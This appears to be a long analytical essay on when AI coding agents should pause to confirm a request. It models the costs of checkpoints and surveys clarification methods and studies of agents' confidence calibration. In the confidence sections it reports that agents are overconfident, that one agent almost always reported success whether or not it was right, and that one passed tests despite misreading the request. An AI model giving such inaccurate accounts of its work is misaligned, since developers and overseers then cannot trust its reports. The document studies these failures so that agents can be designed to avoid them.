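Checkpoints would add to the stops agents already make. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. The post lists only the common reasons. The last column is a judgement based on Anthropic's short descriptions.

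| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Could an early checkpoint replace this stop? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes, if the approaches would give the user different results |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Rarely, since the need tends to arise during the work |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Often |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Sometimes, if the agent can foresee what it needs |
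| To get approval before an action | 11% | Rarely, since the user is approving an action |

Only 13% of the stops were clearly about the meaning of the request, so the total number of stops is a poor measure of how often an agent checks its reading. Many of the other stops would still happen after a checkpoint.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's rate of asking for clarification on the most complex tasks is over double its rate on the simplest ones, and also over double the rate at which humans interrupt it. Summaries of Anthropic's post disagree about which comparison "more than twice as often" refers to. Neither comparison shows that the questions were useful. The company notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures.

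The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a checkpoint that takes 20 seconds to read would lengthen it by almost half. At the peak in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. An extra 20 seconds would make no practical difference to a turn that long, unless the developer had already left and the agent had to wait for them to return.

Experienced users may find a compulsory stop more irritating. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. It advises against rules that require approval for every action, because these add friction without necessarily making anything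 safer. That objection applies less to a checkpoint, which requires one approval per request, but an unconditional checkpoint on a series of 45-second turns would come close to requiring approval for every action.

### Making the stop cheaper

The simplest way to reduce the burden on the developer is for the agent to stop once, while the developer is still there. This conflicts with the advice to read the project first, since a thorough search may take so long that the developer leaves. A reasonable compromise is to ask immediately about anything unclear from the request alone, such as what "paginate" means. When the question depends on the code, the agent can quickly search for the facts that would change its reading of the request, then explore the rest after the developer answers. It should stop again only if it later finds something that contradicts what the developer confirmed.

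Grouping questions reduces how often the developer has to switch tasks. Suppose an agent has three questions that each take 20 seconds to answer, and each interruption adds two minutes of switching. The questions take seven minutes if asked separately and three if asked together. These figures are invented, and neither the ProAIDE nor the Sidecar study tested grouped questions. Grouping saves no switching time if the developer is already watching the agent. It also works badly when one answer determines the next question. If the developer meant the accounting file, for example, there is no need to ask which row to keep in the customer download. Requests for credentials fit well in the same message because the agent will need them whichever reading is right.

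The agent can save the developer from composing a reply by presenting its interpretation of the request as a default, which the developer can accept with one key or correct by typing. The developer still has to read the interpretation, and a default makes it easier to approve without reading, a risk that grows as people get used to a prompt. A default that takes effect after a few minutes of silence, like Claude Code's timed questions, also removes the idle time, but the agent then proceeds without confirmation whenever the developer is away.

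The agent can also keep working while it waits, as long as it only reads. It could find the code that builds the export, look for existing tests and work out which other features use the same function. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the only loss is some computing time. Working ahead saves only the time the agent would have spent reading anyway. If that is three minutes and the developer is away for 40, the result arrives three minutes sooner than if the agent had done nothing. If the developer replies within a minute or two, the reading could make up for most of the delay.

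If the agent finds the answer to its own question during that time, it can add the answer to the message so the developer has less to work out. It shouldn't rewrite the question while the developer is answering, because a "yes" could then confirm a reading they never saw.

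## Deciding which requests to confirm

A checkpoint pays for itself when the rework it prevents, on average, would take longer than the check. That depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the agent's reading is right
- *d*, the detection rate, or the probability that a developer who sees a wrong reading notices the mistake
- *L*, the time saved by catching a wrong reading before the work instead of after it
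- *C*, the time the check costs

If the agent starts without asking, the developer loses *L* whenever the reading is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If the agent asks first, the developer pays *C* every time and still loses *L* when the reading is wrong and they miss the mistake. The expected loss is then *C* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Asking is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *C*

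The left side is the time a check saves on average. Solving for *p* gives the probability below which the agent should ask:

*p* < 1 − *C* / (*d* × *L*)

### Why no single threshold suits every task

Suppose a check takes three minutes, developers notice 70% of misreadings, and the agent has a 90% chance of having understood the request. If a misreading would waste 40 minutes, the check saves 0.1 × 0.7 × 40 = 2.8 minutes on average, slightly less than the time it takes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If a misreading would waste 120 minutes, the check saves 8.4 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

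| Time lost if the developer finds the mistake late | Ask when *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.57 |
| 40 minutes | 0.89 |
| 120 minutes | 0.96 |
| 480 minutes | 0.99 |

The agent should never ask for confirmation when a misreading would waste less than about four minutes, even if it is very unsure what the user meant, because fixing the mistake is quicker than checking for it.

These values of *d* and *C* are invented, but they show the problem with a fixed rule such as "ask until you are 95% confident". Here, 95% is the right threshold only when a misreading wastes about 86 minutes, and the published 97% rule is right only when it wastes about 143. On a ten-minute task, either rule would make the agent ask far too often. On a task where a misreading wastes a whole day, an agent that is 98% likely to be right should still ask, but both rules would let it start.

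*L* is usually smaller than the length of the task. In the pagination case, the server change would still have been usable after a switch to numbered pages, so only the work on the page was at risk. *L* and *C* also have to measure the same thing, either delay or the developer's attention. An agent that spends two hours on a wrong reading delays the result by two hours, but it may take only 15 minutes of the developer's attention. If the check takes three minutes by either measure, a developer who is waiting for the result should want a question whenever *p* is below 0.96. A developer who cares only about their own attention should want one only when *p* is below 0.71.

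The threshold also depends on *C*, which rises when a question interrupts the developer's other work. If the check takes eight minutes instead of three, the threshold for a 120-minute loss falls from 0.96 to 0.90. An agent with a 93% chance of being right should therefore ask a developer who is watching, but not one who is reviewing a colleague's code.

The same arithmetic can roughly estimate when it is worth checking every message. Judging by logs of developer pushback, there is about one visible misreading per 27 messages in an editor. At that rate, a three-minute check on every message would break even only if the average misreading wasted 116 minutes. But the true rate per request is higher. If agents misread one request in ten, the check would break even at 43 minutes.

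### Horvitz's two thresholds

The reasoning behind the rule predates coding agents. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something or see their calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with its best guess filled in.

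Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

Plotted against *p*, this is a straight line, and so are the formulas for asking and doing nothing. Asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the service, and worse when they do, because the question was unnecessary. The best choice at any *p* is the option whose line is highest, so LookOut should do nothing below a lower threshold, act above an upper one, and ask in between.

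A coding agent can rarely do nothing, since the developer has just asked for something, so the relevant threshold is the one between asking and acting. Suppose acting on a right reading scores 0 and acting on a wrong one scores −*L*. Asking scores −*C* if the reading is right and −*C* − (1 − *d*) × *L* if it is wrong. The expected scores for asking and acting are equal at *p* = 1 − *C* / (*d* × *L*), which is the rule above. Horvitz has no separate term for a user who says yes to a wrong guess, so *d* is an addition.

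He expected the thresholds to change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants the action before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. Similarly, a developer could tell a coding agent to ask more readily during a database migration than while building a prototype.

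LookOut also limited the trouble a wrong guess could cause. If it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the user to choose. If the user ignored a question, it showed an apology and disappeared. A coding agent can similarly do only the work that every likely reading requires, but it can't withdraw so easily when a question goes unanswered, because the developer still wants the change.

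### What the rule leaves out

#### Harm that nobody can undo

For irreversible actions, it is simpler to ignore *p* and always require confirmation. *L* measures rework in minutes, and no amount of rework can restore customer records that an agent has deleted without a backup. Setting *L* to a huge value, such as 10,000 minutes, would mean asking whenever *p* is below 0.9996, but no estimate of *p* is likely to be that precise.

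The harness should enforce this, because agents don't seem to become much more careful as the stakes rise. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of DevOps tasks (deploying and running software) based on real incidents. The tests varied how clear the intent was, how clearly the request identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main cause of actions on the wrong target. Cues about possible damage only weakly affected what the agents did.

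#### Users who change a correct reading

The rule assumes that a check never makes things worse. But a developer may misread the agent's message and "correct" a reading that was right. If they do this with probability *f*, and the resulting mistake also costs *L*, the condition becomes

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* − *p* × *f* × *L* > *C*

In the 120-minute example with *p* at 0.9, if developers spoil 2% of correct readings, the average saving falls from 8.4 minutes to 6.2, and the check is still worthwhile. At 5%, the saving falls to 3.0 minutes, exactly the time the check takes. A small *f* matters because most readings are correct, so developers have many more chances to spoil a correct reading than to fix a wrong one.

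#### Users who find out what they want by seeing a result

Sometimes the user has no settled intention for the agent to read. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that intent is partly tacit: people can often judge a particular behaviour more easily than they can state the general rule behind it. People also change what they want as they use the software. In one of their examples, someone doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed the first four-figure one. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a similar point about training coding agents: people often can't say what they expect until a counterexample shows what they left out.

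If people recognise a wrong result more easily than they can describe the right one, the agent can help by including a concrete example in its confirmation message. But if developers form a preference only after weeks of use, they will honestly confirm a reading they later reject. A quick prototype may then be more useful than a question, as long as discarding it wastes little work.

#### Answers that help with later requests

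A confirmation can also be more useful than the rule implies, because the answer may apply to later requests. If a developer explains once that "duplicate" means two rows with the same email address, the agent may not have to ask again. A check that would waste time on a single request could be justified if the answer settles ten later ones. An agent new to a project should therefore ask somewhat more often than the rule suggests, provided the answers are saved.

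### Methods for choosing when and what to ask

The simplest method is to tell the agent it may ask and let it decide when to. *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with details removed, instructs the agent to use a question tool for anything missing but doesn't require it to ask. Matsnev's design adds a fixed threshold for request uncertainty. Neither approach adjusts to how serious a mistake would be. Each method below improves part of the decision, though none calculates the full rule either. All of them select clarifying questions, but an agent could also use them to choose what to mention at a checkpoint.

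#### Ask-or-Assume: a second agent that looks for gaps

An agent may not notice, while writing code, when it guesses at details missing from the request. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, therefore used a separate intent agent to spot missing details. It reviews what the coding agent proposes to do next and requests clarification when it judges that the user's input is needed.

*Ask or Assume?* tests a two-agent system on versions of the SWE-bench Verified issues with details removed, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness. The system resolved 69.40% of the issues, compared with 61.20% for a standard single agent, which brought it closer to agents working from the complete issues. A later version of the paper extends the tests to other proprietary and open-weight models.

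Edwards and Schuster describe the system's uncertainty as well calibrated because the system asked fewer questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Asking more on complex tasks is useful because they tend to have a larger *L*. But this pattern doesn't show calibration in the sense of stated probabilities that match how often the agent is right, so it doesn't provide a *p* for the rule.

An independent test found a smaller benefit. *CONTRA* ran the method with four models on ClarifyCodeBench, the set of short programming problems with details deleted. Compared with letting the model decide, the second agent raised the share of missing details the system asked about from 19% to 24%, but lowered the share of questions that found a missing detail from 42% to 33%. The method was designed for repositories, which give a second agent more to examine, so short problems may understate its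 benefit.

#### CONTRA: questions whose answers change the program

*CONTRA* describes a method of the same name for discarding questions that don't matter. The method first generates as many candidate questions as it can. In each round, a model looks for new questions twice, once with the existing list and once without it, and then merges duplicates. The search ends after two rounds with no new questions, or at a set limit. The model also writes two plausible answers to each question.

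Each question then has to pass three checks. It must concern behaviour that the task requires. The request must not already answer it, and a model that marks it as answered has to cite the text that answers it. The two answers must lead to programs that behave differently.

For the customer export, one question might be whether to keep the newer or the older of two rows. The method would generate three programs that keep the newer row and three that keep the older one, then run all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs for that answer agree on it, so a single buggy program can't create a false difference. The two groups would produce different outputs for a customer with an old row for Madrid and a new one for Seville, so the method would keep the question. It would drop a question about how to store the rows in memory, because all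 six programs should produce the same file.

The agent asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five. After each answer, it drops any question that the answer has settled. These are the average results for four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro):

| Method | Questions that found a missing detail | Missing details asked about | F1 (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 42% | 19% | 0.25 |
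| Ask-or-Assume | 33% | 24% | 0.27 |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% | 0.20 |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 0.41 |

ClarifyGPT also compares programs, but it generates them all from the same unclear request and asks a question when they behave differently. A bug in one program can cause such a difference, which may explain why so many of ClarifyGPT's questions were useless. With GPT-5-mini, removing the behaviour check from CONTRA lowered the share of useful questions from 36% to 28% but raised coverage from 35% to 39%, so the check also discards some good questions.

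Even the best method in the table missed most of the deleted details, and more than half of its questions uncovered none of them. It also needs six programs for every question that reaches the last check. That is manageable for short Python problems, but for a change to a large project, running any of the six might require a database and several services.

The behaviour check shows that an answer makes a difference, but not how large the difference is or how likely the agent's own guess is to be wrong. A question passes whether its answer affects one odd row or every customer. The agent could estimate *p* and *L* for each surviving question and then apply the rule. If it is already stopping to ask something, adding another question to the same message may take only 20 seconds. If a wrong guess would lose 40 minutes, that question is worth adding whenever *p* is below about 0.99, although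 stopping just to ask it is worthwhile only when *p* is below 0.89.

#### Training a model to ask useful questions

Another approach is to train a model by rewarding it for good questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) built CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only asks questions. It sends them all at once, before a separate coding agent starts work, and a simulated user answers them using the complete issue.

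To decide what to reward, the researchers first measured which missing information most reduced a coding agent's success rate. They sorted the information in GitHub issues into six categories, removed different combinations, and gave 700 of the shortened issues to an agent that could not ask questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each category contributed to success. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The expected behaviour contributed less. This order is tentative because the confidence intervals overlapped. It may also be specific to bug reports, where an error message can show the agent where the fault is. A request for a new feature has no error message, and the expected behaviour is most of what the agent needs to know.

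They also studied which questions a user could answer. GPT-5 counted a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the requested information and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask about things a user could observe, such as the web address in an error message. Unanswerable ones asked about the program's internal state, such as which part of its error handling had failed.

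CLARITI earned rewards for asking relevant, answerable questions and for avoiding repetition. The coding agent resolved 36.80% of the shortened issues with CLARITI's questions, the same as with questions from the much larger GPT-5, though CLARITI asked fewer on average (3.0 versus 5.1). Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, possibly because irrelevant answers distracted the coding agent.

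In terms of the rule, this lowers *C* without losing the benefit of asking. But every issue in the test had something missing, so the results don't show whether CLARITI would avoid asking questions when a request is complete. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses a reward that bears more directly on when to ask. It trains agents that search databases or book services, and rewards each question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, so a question about something already certain should earn little.

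#### Remembering earlier clarifications

A person tends to be unclear in the same ways from one request to the next. For example, a data scientist who asks an agent to "normalize" a column may always mean z-scores, which measure distance from the average. The agent's default might be to scale the values to run from 0 to 1. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CAPA, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can learn such habits from earlier sessions.

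CAPA has 600 simulated coding sessions in 60 groups. Within a group, the same simulated user leaves out the same kinds of information and means the same thing by each omission. The assistant sees five finished sessions, including how the user resolved each ambiguity, and then receives five new tasks from that user. It should ask a question only when the earlier sessions don't show what the user means. CAPA compares 12 models with and without those sessions, recording whether the first reply contains working code, how many tasks eventually succeed, and how many turns they take.

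Memory changes the decision by raising *p*. The first time the data scientist asks for normalisation, the agent might put *p* at 0.5 for z-scores. With a 40-minute loss, a check would save 14 minutes on average, well over the three minutes it takes. After five sessions in which the user always meant z-scores, *p* might be 0.95. A check would then save only 1.4 minutes on average, less than it takes, so the agent should go ahead without one.

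The benchmark makes this easier than in practice because its users never change their habits. A real data scientist may want z-scores in one project and values between 0 and 1 in the next. If the agent carries the old meaning over, it will misread the request with high confidence, an error that a conditional checkpoint misses. Xu and colleagues propose a gate that controls when the assistant uses a person's history. A simpler safeguard is for the agent to confirm the assumption implicitly as it starts, by saying "Using z-scores, as in the sales project."

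### Has plan mode become obsolete?

Ayman Nadeem founded Nuanced, a start-up whose desktop coding app was built around planning. The user discussed an idea in a chat, the app pointed out ambiguities and decisions, and this process produced a lasting specification before any coding began. Nadeem (2026) explains in *Plan mode is dead* why she now thinks this approach was a mistake.

In her account, plans used to both give the agent precise enough instructions and help people understand what they were building. She believes better models are making such detailed instructions unnecessary, since users don't need to be asked about decisions a model can make reliably. She argues that helping people understand matters more than ever, but that plan modes do it badly, especially for someone running many agents. Nuanced's early users had little interest in its long, model-written specifications. The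 company added a guided tour of the important parts, but this only put more text on the screen.

She also objects to finishing the plan before starting to build, because people often try something, learn from it and change their minds. In a Chinese translation of the essay by the technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), she prefers that the agent act, check the result, clarify and adjust. She thinks the AI should decide when a task needs planning, so the user doesn't have to remember to switch modes.

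#### The argument in terms of the rule

Most of Nadeem's case amounts to a higher *p* and a higher *C*. Better models misread fewer requests, and a developer who runs many agents loses more time to each interruption. Suppose *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.97 and *C* from three minutes to eight, with *d* still at 0.7. The loss from a misreading above which a check saves time on average then rises from 43 minutes to 381, or over six hours. For a two-hour loss, the check would save an average of 2.5 minutes and take eight, so she is right on these numbers.

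The unread specifications also suggest a lower *d*, since people don't notice mistakes in text they have skipped. She also thinks wrong turns do far less harm than they used to, which would mean a lower *L*. But an agent that checks its own work reduces *L* only for mistakes its checks can reveal. For example, it can find out that infinite scroll doesn't load, but not that the developer wanted a Next button.

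#### When the loss grows too

As agents improve, developers give them longer tasks. If a misreading wastes 480 minutes instead of 120, a check at the new values of *p* and *C* saves 10.1 minutes, which again justifies the eight minutes it takes. Whether checkpoints become obsolete therefore depends on whether the time lost to a misreading grows faster than misreadings become rarer and checks take longer. In this example, the change in *p* and *C* raised the break-even loss about ninefold, so *L* would have to grow as much to cancel it out.

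Parallel agents can increase *L* too. In *The Factory Model*, Osmani argues that when someone runs 20 to 50 agents, a vague requirement spreads through dozens of runs, and each one goes wrong in a slightly different way. This seems to contradict Nadeem's conclusion, but the two may have different situations in mind. If 20 agents work on unrelated requests, their checkpoints compete for the developer's attention, and *C* rises. If the agents share one request, a single confirmation before the work is divided can protect all of them. When a misreading would cause ten minutes of rework per agent, that one check could prevent 200 minutes of rework. The agent that divides the work should therefore confirm the reading, and the others shouldn't ask about the same point again.

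Developers and vendors still disagree about the general advice. In *How I Use Claude Code*, Tane (2026) says he never lets Claude write code until he has reviewed and approved a written plan, and he credits this with preventing wasted effort. Anthropic's lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, recommends starting in plan mode because rework is slow once a reviewer has the finished change. Both arguments rest on a large *L*, and neither includes a measurement.

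In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) reports giving the same coding task to 10 to 15 job candidates and noticing that the more time they spent planning with an AI tool, the longer and more complex the implementation became. He says he doesn't know why. Candidates who wanted to build something elaborate may have planned more. But if planning itself leads people to ask for more, a checkpoint should avoid offering extra features as options.

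Jiqizhixin also summarises replies to Nadeem on the forum Hacker News. One developer defended plan mode for large codebases, saying it lets people examine an agent's approach before they lose track of the design. Another, who claimed to work on Claude Code, used the mode less and less because models now understood the task better, and said it had only ever been a prompt to plan first. Ronacher (2025) had also found Claude's file-writing tools still present in plan mode, with reminders not to use them. Anthropic's current documentation describes a block on edits, so either the mode has changed or these accounts missed part of it. Either way, complaints about plan mode may not apply to an enforced checkpoint, and a three-sentence reading requires far less work from the developer than Nuanced's specifications did.

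#### Preferences that a better model can't infer

Better models won't raise *p* equally on every request. If nothing in the project or the developer's history favours numbered pages over infinite scroll, even the most capable model has to guess. A model can learn from a person's past choices, but Krentsel and colleagues point out that two models could match every past choice and still disagree about the next one. As models resolve more questions from the code, an agent should ask less often, but a larger share of its questions will be about preferences that only the developer can supply.

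That supports a short conditional checkpoint when the developer has a preference but hasn't stated it. When the developer has no preference yet, Nadeem's approach of building something and adjusting it is better. The pagination developer knew at once that something was missing, which suggests a preference that one question could have revealed. Someone choosing the look of a new dashboard may need to see two rough versions first, and asking them to approve a description would only delay seeing those versions.

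## Whether stated confidence matches correctness

A conditional checkpoint usually relies on the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers who have compared such estimates with results on coding tasks have found them far too high, and often barely higher on the tasks the agent solved than on the ones it failed. But the researchers mostly asked agents whether they would succeed, and a checkpoint is meant to test whether the agent has understood the request.

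### Confidence in the reading and confidence in success

If an agent can succeed only by carrying out the right reading, then

P(success) = P(reading right) × P(success given the right reading)

A developer can't tell from a single figure for the chance of success whether the agent is unsure of its reading of the request or of the implementation. An agent that is 90% sure of its reading and 50% sure of the implementation should state a 45% chance of success (0.9 × 0.5), and so should one that is 50% sure of its reading and 90% sure of the implementation. Settling the reading would raise the first agent's chance of success only to 50%, but the second agent's to 90%.

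The rule for deciding when to ask uses only the first factor, the chance that the reading is right. This chance is at least as high as the chance that the work succeeds, so an agent that really had a 97% chance of success would have at least a 97% chance of having understood the request. A low estimate of success, even if accurate, is much less informative, since a 45% chance of success fits any chance of a right reading from 45% to 100%.

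The formula also assumes that success means giving the user what they wanted. Benchmarks measure success with tests instead, and an agent can pass them despite misreading the request, as one did with the command parser that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are poorly calibrated if they are too high or too low overall, and they discriminate poorly if they don't separate right cases from wrong ones. Suppose two agents each receive ten requests and understand eight. Agent A states 80% confidence every time, while Agent B states 90% for the eight it understood and 70% for the two it misread.

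| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.22 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.5 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that was right. Agent A has one group, with 80% stated confidence and 80% of cases right, so its error is 0. Agent B's stated confidence is 10 points too low on eight requests and 70 points too high on two, so its error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.22.

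The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the reading was right and 0 if it was wrong. Agent A's score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Agent A's scores are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5.

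Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't help anyone choose which requests to confirm. It is the same for all ten, so any threshold would select all of them or none. Agent B is worse calibrated, but an 80% threshold would select exactly the two requests it misread.

Real scores can behave like agent A's. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) computed a score for a small coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from the probabilities of the words it generated, then adjusted the score to match outcomes. On command-line tasks, the score had an ECE of 0.006, which is almost perfect, but an AUROC of 0.482, which is no better than guessing. The model solved 22.5% of the tasks, so stating 22.5% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.174, compared with 0.175 for the computed score.

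### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each task, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this agent could read the task and the repository but couldn't run or change any code. During the work, it saw the attempt so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to look for bugs before estimating.

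| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

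Before starting work, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. Nearly every estimate was at the top of the scale, so the estimates were almost no help in identifying the harder tasks.

For all three models, a developer would have predicted success more accurately by assuming the model's average success rate than by using its estimates. Stating 35% for every GPT task would have given a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better, while GPT's estimates before the work scored 0.33. For Gemini, the average would have scored 0.17 and the estimates scored 0.77. For Claude, the scores were 0.20 and 0.34. The comparison slightly favors the averages, which the models didn't have in advance, but a team that keeps records would have them.

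The AUROCs for confidence stated before the work, 0.53 to 0.64, suggest that it separates correct from incorrect results weakly at best. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude), so the true AUROCs could be close to chance or high enough to be fairly useful.

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, even though they had less information. None of the differences was significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task about a new dark-mode setting for a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of an option. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

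The agents erred mostly toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, they estimated at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of their predictions on failed tasks, but less than a 30% chance in only 11% of their predictions on solved ones. Asking a second model wouldn't have helped much, because before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

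Confidence often fell during the work, but the drop was of little use for predicting failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more on tasks Claude went on to solve than on those it failed. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have interrupted successful attempts at least as often as failed ones.

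### Whether agents learn from failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested more models and found the same overconfidence. The researchers first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, warning that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance, but newer and larger models generally did no better at this. The Claude models were an exception, as the more capable ones were less overconfident and apparently better at telling the tasks apart. For this test, the researchers turned off extended reasoning, with which a model could have solved a task before giving its estimate.

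In a second experiment, models received nine contracts for Python tasks, one at a time. A model could decline a contract or accept it, and an accepted contract earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Each model saw the results of its earlier contracts and had instructions to learn from its failures. Even so, every model's average stated chance of success stayed above 50%.

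Some models nevertheless made better decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, although its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and earned roughly nothing. All the models acted fairly consistently on their own estimates, accepting contracts when their confidence was above some threshold. This suggests that an agent can apply such a rule consistently and still choose badly because its confidence estimates are wrong.

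In the third experiment, models worked on 499 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Over the first few steps, they got better at distinguishing issues they would solve from those they wouldn't, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they would solve. They then got worse at it as their confidence slowly rose on the others too. If confidence in a reading of a request behaves similarly, the best time to ask for it may be after a short look at the code. Models that used extended reasoning gave no better estimates than those that didn't.

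Developers now use newer models than these, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which *SWE-Clar* tested. A stronger model may look less overconfident simply because it succeeds more often. If a model keeps stating 75% confidence while its success rate rises from 35% to 65%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10. In June 2026, Matsnev found that five other models, also not the latest, were overconfident on shopping, household and website tasks. ECE for GPT-5.1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

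### Why these tests say little about readings

SWE-bench Pro uses tests to decide whether the agent succeeded, and nobody compares the agent's reading of a task with what a person meant. Suppose Gemini had read 95% of those tasks correctly. It would then have succeeded on 23% of the tasks it read correctly (0.22 / 0.95). If it had said it was 99% sure of its reading, its confidence would have been only 4 points too high, and nearly all its overconfidence would have been about the implementation. The results don't rule this out, so an agent that is badly overconfident about success could still judge well whether it has understood the request.

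However, an agent may remain confident when it has misread a request. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business software, where it almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. Faulty code produced error messages, but breaches of company policy usually did not. In one case, the agent assumed without evidence that damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge and wrote working code based on that assumption. Similarly, infinite scroll runs without errors even if the developer wanted numbered pages, so an agent that judges itself by error messages would have no reason to lower its confidence.

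Some confidence methods predict something even less related to the user's intent. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) trains a small model to predict whether a larger agent's code will run without exceptions. An accurate prediction could save a developer from broken code, but it wouldn't flag the infinite scroll, because that code would run.

### Asking about the request separately

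Matsnev's two-number design comes closer to what a checkpoint needs because it scores uncertainty about the request separately. On his shopping and household tasks, half of which were incomplete, results at the default threshold of 0.5 varied greatly between models.

| Model | Shopping: share of stops that were needed | Shopping: share of incomplete requests caught | Household: share of stops that were needed | Household: share of incomplete requests caught |
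|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

Since half the requests were incomplete, an agent that stopped at random would have been right about half the time. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS did worse than that. GPT-5.1 did much better on the household tasks, where the incomplete requests contained phrases such as "put a mug somewhere". In the shopping requests, Matsnev removed details such as colour, and the shortened requests could still seem complete.

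The same score also meant different things for different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 48% to 4%. DeepSeek still caught nearly all of them and made fewer needless stops. A team therefore can't copy a threshold from one model to another.

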